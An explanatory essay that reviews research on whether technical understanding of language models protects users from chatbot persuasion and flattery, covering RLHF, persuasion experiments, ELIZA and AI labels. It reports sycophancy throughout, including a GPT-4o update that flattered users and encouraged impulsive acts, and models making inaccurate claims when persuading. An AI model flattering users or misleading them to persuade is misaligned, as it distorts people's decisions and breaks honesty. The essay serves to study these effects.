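# Does knowing how language models work protect people from their persuasion?

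## How language models persuade and flatter, and how their influence is measured

A language model is a program that developers train to predict text and then to answer people in conversation. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model with a chat window. People ask chatbots about politics, health, money and their own quarrels, and the replies can change what they think. Persuasion is a change in a person's attitude, belief or choice caused by a message or conversation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted.

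Many people assume that someone who understands how a language model works will be harder for it to flatter or persuade. Mechanistic understanding here means knowing how developers build and train the models and why the models produce the text they do. (Researchers who study a model's internals use similar words for something else.) A user may also know that the speaker is an AI, what someone has instructed it to achieve, what manipulation looks like, or a lot about the subject being discussed. There is no reason to expect these kinds of knowledge to protect equally well. Testing the assumption requires knowing how chatbots come to please and persuade people, and how experiments measure the result.

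### How a chatbot is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in passages from a very large collection of text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable in future. A pretrained model can continue almost any document plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions.

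Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the examples used for ChatGPT as ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the highly rated ones. A score can reflect whether a response is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. When the scores are based on people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

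People cannot score every answer by hand. Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks the better one, and train a second program, the reward model, to assign scores that fit those choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what follows when raters lean towards agreement. In the standard model of such choices, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

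P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. Reinforcement learning, in an idealized form, multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β stands for the strength of the optimization.

Suppose a user states a false belief, the model initially endorses it in 30% of its answers, and raters prefer the endorsing answer to the correcting one 55% of the time. The odds of endorsement then grow by a factor of 55/45, or 1.22, for each unit of β. The model endorses the belief in 34% of its answers at β = 1 and in 54% at β = 5. A slight preference among raters can thus become a strong tendency in the model. If the model almost never endorsed the belief initially, training has little to amplify.

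Human raters tend to favour agreeable answers only modestly, and the strength of this preference varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three large sets of human comparisons between answers, using an automated grader that took account of whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The most common result was a tie in agreeableness. Otherwise, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three datasets. The margin was often widest when the user was right. When users made false claims about moral and personal matters, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

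Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found other sources of pressure towards agreement. Automated judges can replace human raters in training. A small model showed 2.95 points more unwarranted agreement when the grading instructions stressed values such as supportiveness than when they played those values down. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. Someone who has learned that models flatter because raters like flattery therefore knows only part of the cause.

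In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation is the company's own early assessment, though it fits the mathematics. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. It began to withdraw the update within days.

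### Facts, flattery and authority

A chatbot can change someone's mind in three ways. One is argument, in which the model supplies reasons and facts that may be true, false or selectively chosen. A chatbot instructed to defend one side can mislead using only true statements if it leaves out other relevant facts.

Flattery and validation affect how people feel about themselves and about the speaker. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of sycophancy: informational, which endorses a user's factual claims; cognitive, which endorses judgements; and affective, which endorses feelings. They also separate flattery from deception. A flatterer may say nothing false but praise more than the case merits, so checking the facts will not always expose the flattery. Human flatterers usually want something in return, and people commonly defend themselves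 by asking what it is. That question helps less with a model, whose flattery comes from its training data and objectives. Sycophancy also tends to confirm what users already think, whereas a company or campaign that instructs a chatbot to persuade can choose any view to promote.

The last route is perceived authority. Fluent, confident and technical prose can make the speaker seem expert, and people may defer to an apparent expert without weighing the reasons. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this from an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders argued for answers to quiz questions. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and at a much higher reading level. Words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", statistically explained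 part of Claude's advantage in persuasion, but this analysis was exploratory, and such words may stand in for other features of the text.

The routes overlap in practice. A long list of facts gives people something to reason about, and its length may also convince them that the speaker knows the subject.

### How researchers measure persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used a now-typical design. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to talk to a model instructed to argue for a set position or to have no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations ran for two to ten exchanges and averaged nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again.

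The comparison group shows how much agreement would have changed without the conversation. If average agreement rises from 45 to 57 among people who talked to the model, and from 45 to 47 among people who did not, the conversation accounts for 10 points, not 12. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation. Some researchers also have the comparison group chat with an AI about a neutral topic, which removes any effect of merely chatting.

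Without a comparison group, raw figures can make persuasion look much stronger than it is. In the quiz experiment, people chose the correct answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, but people who took the quiz alone already got 70.2% of the questions right.

A confidence interval shows how far chance may have moved an estimate. In the *Levers* experiments, models told to argue with facts and evidence were 2.29 points more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.84 to 2.75. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. An interval that includes zero is consistent with no difference.

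Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert a difference to a standardized effect, d, by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In the quiz experiment, people gave the answer their persuader wanted on 67.5% of questions when the persuader was Claude and on 59.9% when it was a human. The difference is 7.6 points and the standard deviation is about 19.8, so d = 7.6 / 19.8, or 0.38. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, the average person in Claude's group complied more often than about 65% of people in the human persuader's group did. This d compares Claude with a human persuader, so it doesn't measure Claude's effect relative to no persuader.

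People's opinion of a chatbot is a separate outcome from its effect on them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) note that how persuasive people think a message is rarely matches how much it changes anyone's attitudes. They criticize OpenAI for rating the political risk of its o1 model mainly on such impressions. Someone may find a chatbot pushy and still shift their attitude by ten points. Lower trust ratings after a lesson about language models therefore don't prove that the lesson protects people. A study would have to show that chatbots change attitudes less among people who took the lesson than among people who didn't.

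### How persuasive current models are

The *Levers* experiments covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political positions. Across conditions, they moved people by an average of 9.4 points. Conversation moved people about three points more than a 200-word written message, and between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the individual, the technique that has caused most public worry, added only 0.43 points. Developers' choices after pretraining mattered more, as two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved people.

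Most of the persuasion came from factual claims, whether or not they were true. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that conditions with more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. They rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the conditions that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The inaccuracy itself does not seem to have increased persuasion, since explicit instructions to fabricate information produced more false claims but no more persuasion.

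Liu and colleagues tested false advice in a quiz that paid people for correct answers. Human persuaders were paid when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for, which was wrong about half the time. Claude got people to choose the wrong answer in 45.7% of cases, compared with 35.4% for the human persuaders. People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly, compared with 55.1% under Claude's misleading advice and 82.4% under its honest advice. A second model, DeepSeek v3, beat humans only when arguing for wrong answers, and that comparison used the human persuaders from the earlier study. Both models lost influence as the quiz went on, mainly when they argued for wrong answers. After confidently resisting a piece of Claude's bad advice, people followed its advice on 60.5% of questions instead of 72.6%. They seem to have learned from experience to be wary of that particular adviser,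 although people who notice errors may differ from those who do not.

The human opponents in the quiz study were ordinary members of the public. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against stronger human opponents, including world champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The figures below are points on a 0 to 100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

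| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

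The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not reliably improve their performance. The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI used fewer words of certainty than the humans did, so confident wording did not explain its lead here. That weakens the case for this cue to authority, which had seemed important in the quiz experiment, and supports the volume of information as the explanation.

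Language models do not always persuade better than other methods, however. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved attitudes to immigration policy about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than ordinary campaign advertisements. They told their chatbots to listen, show compassion and build rapport, and the chatbots typically wrote about 260 or 280 words per conversation. In the *Levers* experiments, a similar listening-based approach did worse than telling the model to be persuasive, so the instructions may explain much of the difference in results. Participants in all these studies were also paid, whereas campaigns have to get voters to talk to a chatbot.

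The effects shrink with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the expert contests, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, the AI persuaded people to give an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but that effect had also disappeared when people made a new donation decision some months later. One conversation seldom changes someone's mind permanently, but it can influence a decision they make straight away.

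Participants were also poor at noticing when they were being misled. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). False claims were associated with attitude change about as strongly as true ones. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the topic (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

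## The argument that understanding protects, premise by premise

The belief that understanding protects people from a talking machine is older than language models. In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversations. He wrote that such programs could dazzle even experienced observers, but that once someone explains in plain language how one works, "its magic crumbles away". The observer then thinks "I could have written that" and comes to see the program as a curiosity. Weizenbaum published his explanation to produce this reaction.

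ELIZA was easy to explain. It searched each sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to one of them. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", the rule found "you" and "me", kept the word between them and put a stock phrase in front, which produced "What makes you think I hate you". If the program found no keyword, it usually printed an empty remark to keep the conversation going.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London similarly urged users to remind themselves repeatedly of what the systems do. In his example, someone who gives a bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. He hoped such reminders would stop people from crediting the systems with capacities they lack and help them decide how far to trust the systems. In a video made for the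 experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), the narrator explains next-word prediction and says people need to know how the models work to use them "more safely and effectively".

Weizenbaum and Shanahan were mainly concerned with anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a machine as more human than it is. The claim that understanding language models also helps people resist persuasion goes further, because someone can be sure that a chatbot has no beliefs and still accept its argument for a tax cut.

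### Weizenbaum's secretary

Weizenbaum also supplied the best-known counterexample. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time, asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He retold the story in a 1976 book and concluded that even short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, 2024). The tendency to credit computers with understanding and intelligence later became known as the ELIZA effect.

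The story is weak evidence. Berry and Ciston, who study the program's archives, discussed whether the women in Weizenbaum's accounts were composites of several users, although by August 2024 they were fairly certain that they knew the secretary's name. Even if he reported the episode accurately, it shows only that she wanted privacy, which people also want for a diary without supposing that it understands them. Watching a colleague write a program isn't the same as knowing its rules, and Weizenbaum said only that she knew it was a program. He didn't report that ELIZA changed her mind about anything.

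He did not think the illusion was unbreakable. Users played along, partly because they were told to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, but they would not defend the illusion "against all odds". It could collapse when the replies became too hard to make sense of, even for people who had never heard of a keyword rule. Current models produce far fewer replies of that sort, so users are now less likely to lose the illusion this way.

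### The argument in five steps

To get from understanding to protection, all of the following have to be true.

1. Understanding how a model works tells the user that its replies may be one-sided or flattering.
2. The user recalls this while talking to it.
3. The user recognizes the slant or the flattery in this particular conversation.
4. The user corrects for it by about the right amount.
5. The influence runs through the judgement that the user corrects.

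The whole argument can fail often even if each premise is quite likely to hold. If each held in 80% of the conversations in which the earlier ones held, all five would hold in about 33% of conversations (0.8⁵). A correction that is too small still removes some of the influence, but one more than twice the size of the bias leaves the user further from the truth than no correction would.

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out a similar chain in 1994. They used the term mental contamination for unwanted judgements, emotions or behaviour that arise from mental processes people are unaware of or cannot control. To remove the contamination, people must be aware of the influence, be motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their responses to adjust them. The popular argument about language models assumes that people have this motivation,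 but someone who has asked a model for an opinion on her own work may not want to discount its praise.

### Five kinds of knowledge

"Understanding" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a user can have one without another. Suppose an engineer asks a bank's chatbot to judge her plan to sell sensors that warn dairy farms when a milk pump is about to fail.

| Kind of knowledge | What she might know | What she could still miss |
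|---|---|---|
| Identity | An AI writes the replies | Whether the plan deserves the praise |
| Instructions | The bank has told the chatbot to promote its loans | Which drawbacks of the loans the chatbot omits |
| Training | Raters' preferences pushed the model towards agreement | How strong the push is for a question like hers |
| Tactics | A persuader may praise first and make a request afterwards | Whether this praise is a tactic or a fair opinion |
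| Subject matter | How dairy farms choose and pay suppliers | Why the chatbot got it wrong |

Suppose she has trained language models at work. She knows that she is talking to an AI, and she could explain why training on raters' preferences leads to flattery. But she has never sold anything to a farm. Her plan assumes that 5% of the 4,000 farms in her region will subscribe in the first year at £600 each, which would bring in £120,000. The chatbot calls 5% a cautious estimate, and her knowledge of training doesn't help her judge whether it is. A farm supplier who has never heard of a reward model, but knows that about 1% of farms try a new supplier in its first year, would see that £24,000 is more realistic.

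Her technical knowledge could also lead her to the wrong explanation. When the chatbot recommends borrowing £80,000 to grow faster, she may attribute its enthusiasm to ordinary sycophancy, when in fact the bank instructed it to encourage borrowing. Marketing researchers use the term "persuasion knowledge" for people's beliefs about who is trying to persuade them, why and by what tactics. A course on how developers build models need not teach any of this.

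### Knowing that a reply may be slanted

A good account of training gives reason to expect flattery. Shanahan illustrates this with an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half detests. Before any training on human feedback, a model asked to complete a sentence about Frump might be equally likely to produce a compliment or a crude insult. After that training, the output depends on which likely words "users and raters would most approve of", and may be something safe, such as "a well-known politician". Someone who understands this example can predict a pressure towards pleasing answers before seeing one. The engineer can similarly reason that raters probably enjoy encouraging reviews, so the model will tend to write them.

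Many explanations, however, stop at next-word prediction. People who know only this might expect a model to state falsehoods fluently, but they learn little about whether it will take their side. They may even be reassured. Shanahan argues that a simple question-answering system has no communicative intent, meaning that it doesn't understand what the user wants to know or how its answer will affect the user's beliefs. The engineer could conclude that a machine with nothing to gain from her plan has no reason to flatter her, and so won't. Shanahan may be right about intent, but the engineer would be wrong, because a model can flatter her without a motive.

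The models that out-persuaded champion debaters work by predicting text, but a user who learns this may also conclude that a model cannot be very good at arguing. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, notes that people have more than once read his earlier paper as reductionist. He separates the bare model, which only predicts text, from the larger system built on it, which does things and whose behaviour people can sensibly discuss. ELIZA's rules accounted for every reply, and once people saw the rules they had little reason to defer to the program. A description of how developers train a language model does not let anyone trace a given reply to its cause, nor does it weaken the argument in the reply.

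Shanahan himself wrote that how a model is produced matters less than the nature of the finished product. He also described how developers place hidden text in front of a user's question to make a model behave like a helpful assistant. The engineer can infer from this that the bank's chatbot probably has hidden instructions, but not what they are.

### Recalling it during the conversation

Users can remind themselves by making a habit of following Shanahan's advice, and a company can remind them with a notice beside the chat. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, a study of how to stop people from clinging to false beliefs, quotes the decision researchers Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, who call awareness the best protection against psychological traps. They expect people who know about the traps to build tests into their decisions, though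 they don't expect awareness to eliminate the traps. For example, the engineer could make it a rule to ask for the three most serious objections to any plan before she asks for an opinion of it, and this rule works even when she isn't thinking about flattery.

Without a routine of this kind, general knowledge may not come to mind when people need it. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, a review of research on prejudice, argues that to control a bias such as a stereotype, people must recognize that it could affect their behaviour "in that given moment", not just know that they have it. Prejudice differs from flattery in many ways, but most people have stronger social reasons to guard against prejudice, so if anything, knowledge alone is less likely to protect them from flattery.

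People may find it harder to recall what they know about language models when they are concentrating on a conversation with one. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, suspected that people who are thinking carefully about what a message says will sometimes fail to notice that the speaker's personal qualities could bias them. The engineer is more likely to remember how reward models work when she opens the chat window than forty minutes later, when she is comparing battery prices and the chatbot has just solved a problem with her cost table.

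### Recognizing it in this conversation

People can learn to recognize a type of error when it recurs in similar material. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* describes research in which people learned statistical principles and applied them to the same type of problem, but transfer to new domains was "rather elusive". By analogy, the engineer might learn to spot unearned praise in reviews of business plans but miss it when the same chatbot tells her she was right in a quarrel with her co-founder.

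Experience may not close the gap. People often get feedback on only some of their decisions, and it arrives late and could have several causes. They also remember it in their own favour. If the sensors sell badly next year, the engineer could blame the price of milk, and would have little reason to connect the failure with one sentence in a chat about a cautious estimate.

Another obstacle is that people tend to believe the mass media influence others more than themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison called the third-person effect in 1983. In *I see a double edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern for chatbots in a national survey of 1,004 people in the United States. Respondents tended to think that they were better than others at using ChatGPT critically, and that they would benefit more from it. Any one respondent may well be right, but people cannot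 all be more critical than average. The survey recorded beliefs and did not test how easily ChatGPT could sway anyone.

An early ChatGPT experiment came closer to such a test. As The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think* reports, researchers in Germany and Denmark showed people the chatbot's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had advised both for and against the sacrifice, depending on how the researchers worded the question. The advice influenced people's moral judgements even when they knew it came from a machine, and they underestimated its influence.

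Technical knowledge might make this blind spot larger. An engineer who can explain why models flatter has a ready reason to believe that flattery only affects other users. No result described so far shows this happening, but the possibility is a reason not to accept experts' own reports that they are immune. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* also cites the view that decision-makers may not see their own fallibility until they are "personally confronted with it". The quiz takers who followed Claude's advice less often after catching it giving bad advice fit that view. A lecture on training does not confront listeners with their own fallibility unless it includes a demonstration in which a chatbot fools them.

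### Correcting by the right amount

Wilson and Brekke reviewed studies in which researchers warned people about a biasing influence and checked whether they avoided it. In a passage that Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes, they report that awareness sometimes removed the bias completely, while in other studies people adjusted too little, too much or not at all. Priming, in which an earlier task brings an idea to mind and influences a later judgement, can lead people to adjust too much. People who have just been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. But when they realize that an arbitrary event put kindness in their minds, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

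Petty and colleagues directly tested correction in persuasion. They gave 120 students at Ohio State University a speech in favour of compulsory exams for final-year students. Beforehand, the students read an interview in which the speaker either praised their university at the expense of a rival or did the reverse. The researchers then told half of the students not to let their opinion of the speaker affect their ratings. The table gives average support for the exams on a standardized scale, where zero is roughly the average for all students.

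| | Speaker who praised their university | Speaker who insulted it |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Instruction to correct | −0.07 | 0.23 |

Without the instruction, the flattering speaker had an advantage of 0.53, though the evidence for this was weak (p < 0.10). With the instruction, the advantage slightly reversed. This is probably the most encouraging laboratory result for the idea that people can correct for flattery on request, but the clear change was that students who read the insulting speaker gave him more credit. Support for the flattering speaker, whom a sycophantic chatbot resembles, fell by 0.25, which could easily have been chance (p > 0.15).

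In a second experiment, some students thought about the speech carefully enough that the speaker's likability did not affect their attitudes. When the researchers told such students to correct for its influence anyway, the students adjusted for a bias they did not have, and the disliked speaker became more persuasive than the liked one.

The engineer runs the same risk, because she understands training well enough to know the direction of the bias but very little about its size. Suppose the chatbot gives her plan 8 out of 10, and she takes off 2 points because models flatter. If an impartial expert would have given it 6, her estimate is right. If the expert would have given it 3, she is still 3 points too optimistic, and if the expert would have given it 8, she is 2 points too pessimistic and may give up a good business. The same mild preference among raters can lead to slight or strong flattery,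 depending on how hard developers optimize the model for high ratings, and users can't see which applies.

Subtracting points doesn't help at all if the chatbot praises everything equally. If two versions of the plan both get an 8, taking 2 points off each doesn't show which is better. Even an ideally rational user would need some idea of how often the chatbot gives an 8 to bad plans compared with good ones.

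Some users will not try to correct for bias. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* points out that people who feel a bias is justified may strengthen their response instead of restraining it. If the engineer already believes in her plan, she may take the praise as confirmation from a well-read source and see nothing to correct.

### Influence outside the corrected judgement

The last premise has some support. In the large political experiments, most of the persuasion came from factual claims, which users can check. If the engineer doubts that 5% is cautious, she can ring a few farms and ask what they have bought lately.

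But people can correct for a speaker without checking what the speaker said. In the first student experiment, strong arguments produced more support for the exams than weak ones did (0.29 against −0.29), and the instruction to correct did not detectably change that gap. Students who corrected for the speaker did not examine the arguments any more closely. Similarly, a user who discounts a chatbot's compliments as flattery may still accept the facts it lists alongside them. If the chatbot's list of competitors omits the largest one, her reduced score of 6 is still based on an incomplete list.

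Flattery can also affect the thoughts people base a judgement on. Petty and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students saw an advertisement during a programme that put them in a pleasant or a neutral mood. When the product mattered little to the students, a good mood improved their attitude to it without changing their thoughts about it. When the product mattered more, they thought harder, but the good mood still improved their attitude, this time by making their thoughts more favourable. After a cheerful hour with the chatbot, the engineer might come up with several new reasons for optimism and count them as independent evidence because she thought of them herself.

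ELIZA is the extreme case, because it asserted almost nothing that a user could discount. Weizenbaum gave the example of a patient who mentions a long boat ride and whose psychiatrist replies, "Tell me about boats." The patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking. ELIZA's users assumed the same of the program, which preserved their sense of "being heard and understood". Weizenbaum stressed that the users supplied this assumption themselves. Someone who knows the keyword rules could still find it a relief to type out her troubles, and keep typing. The engineer could discount every compliment and still spend the evening polishing her plan with the chatbot when she could have been calling farmers.

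## Knowing that the speaker is an AI

Identity disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI or reading AI-written text. It is the easiest protection to provide, since a company needs only one line above the chat window and users need no training to understand it. But that line leaves out the speaker's purpose. On the bank's website, "You are chatting with an AI assistant" would be equally true if the chatbot had no instructions to sell anything.

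In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book from a shop they had built, using either a search engine or a conversational agent run by a language model. Without telling the customers, the researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the products as sponsored and promoted them in various ways. A customer could therefore know that the agent was an AI without knowing which books it was promoting.

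Knowing that the speaker is an AI could make people trust it less or more. They may discount what a chatbot writes if they think that machines make things up, or trust it more than a salesman or a politician if they think that machines are impartial.

### Labels on written messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for written text in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. GPT-4o wrote four messages of about 100 words, which argued that colleges should pay their athletes, that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts, that importing drugs is unsafe and that geoengineering is too risky. The researchers asked for expert data and a quotation in each message and corrected the factual errors by hand. They chose issues that few people have strong views on because they could only test whether a label reduces persuasion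 if the messages persuaded people.

In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one of the messages. The researchers randomly attributed it to "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", to a human policy expert with the same training, or to nobody. The averages below, from Gallegos and colleagues, are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Stated author | Rise in support | Judged accuracy | Willingness to share |
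|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.49 | 43.93 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.75 | 45.66 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.86 | 45.61 |

Support rose by 9.74 points overall, and none of the differences between the labels was statistically significant. After adjustment for people's initial views, the AI label changed support by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have reduced the shift by less than a fifth. There was no control group without a message, so the 9.74 points may overstate the persuasion, but that can't explain why support rose by similar amounts in all three groups.

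Gallegos and colleagues report that 94.6% of the AI-label group and 89.3% of the human-label group believed the label. These figures are generous, because they include people who had not wondered about the author until the researchers asked. Among participants who passed this check, the AI label moved people 1.82 points less than the human label did, a difference that could just about be due to chance (interval −3.74 to 0.10). The AI label still made no difference compared with no label. This comparison matters more for a labelling law, because human authors would not have to label their work. Older participants were the one exception, as the AI label moved them about three points less than the human label did.

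A bigger weakness is that the label called the AI an "expert", so respect for expertise may have offset any distrust of AI. But plainer notices don't seem to do much better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) estimated that the effect of an AI label on political conversations was small. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" was among the labels that failed to reduce a flattering chatbot's influence.

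### Labels on conversations

A conversation gives people more opportunity to react to whoever is speaking. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people each described either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief they held that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief over two rounds of chat. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor a more human style of writing made a significant difference to either result.

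The deception only partly worked. The researchers never said outright that the expert was human. Of the people in the "expert" group, 45% clearly referred to a person in their closing comments, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding the people who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%, against 42.7%), but treating everyone who left as unpersuaded didn't change the result either.

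Chen and colleagues used a bolder deception in their immigration experiment, in which a chatbot introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as a fellow participant in the study. It argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Across both versions, the chatbot moved attitudes by an average of 0.363 points on a five-point scale, relative to people who watched an unrelated video. The difference between the versions was 0.00 immediately afterwards (standard error 0.033) and 0.018 five weeks later (standard error 0.038). The confidence interval for the immediate difference runs from roughly −0.065 to 0.065, so identifying the chatbot as an AI reduced its immediate effect by at most about 18%. The effect had shrunk by five weeks, so the later estimate is less precise relative to its size.

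This result is slightly surprising because the chatbot's instructions for building rapport included showing vulnerability, which might be expected to seem unconvincing from a machine. But the participants knew they were in a scientific study, and Hedrih (2026) points out in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that this may have made the AI seem more neutral than it would elsewhere. A voter who meets the same chatbot on a party's website might be warier of it.

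Older research found similar results. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an analysis in which Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had about the same effect on attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing what people said they intended to do. The analysis was published in 2023, so it provides little evidence about current chatbots.

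### When a label does weaken the message

The main contrary evidence comes from *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). The participants were people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Claude Sonnet 4 debated the theory with two groups for three rounds. One group knew that their partner was an AI. The researchers told the other group that it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and supported the story with delays, spelling mistakes and an invented background. A comparison group talked to the model about the fire service.

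The researchers expected the AI label to make the AI more persuasive, because people have less reason to be defensive or to worry about losing face in front of a machine. Instead, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were debating an AI and by about 12.9 points among people who thought they were debating a human, a gap of 5.9 points (confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). The study measured changes in belief, so the gap reflects more than a dislike of AI.

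The gap probably overstates the effect of the label, though. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those told this. They had no reason to exclude anyone from the AI group on these grounds, so they compared the more trusting members of one group with everyone in the other. If the 87 changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, including them would shrink the gap to about 4 points. If they didn't change their minds at all, the gap would be less than 2 points.

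Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap. But they gave these ratings after the debate, and people may call the other side biased because they have just resisted its argument. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Boissin's because health matters more to people and because the public has grown more suspicious of chatbots. Both explanations are plausible, but neither experiment tested them.

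*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, also cites work by Teigen and colleagues in which an AI label could make political arguments less persuasive. A review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" weakened messages correcting health misinformation, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

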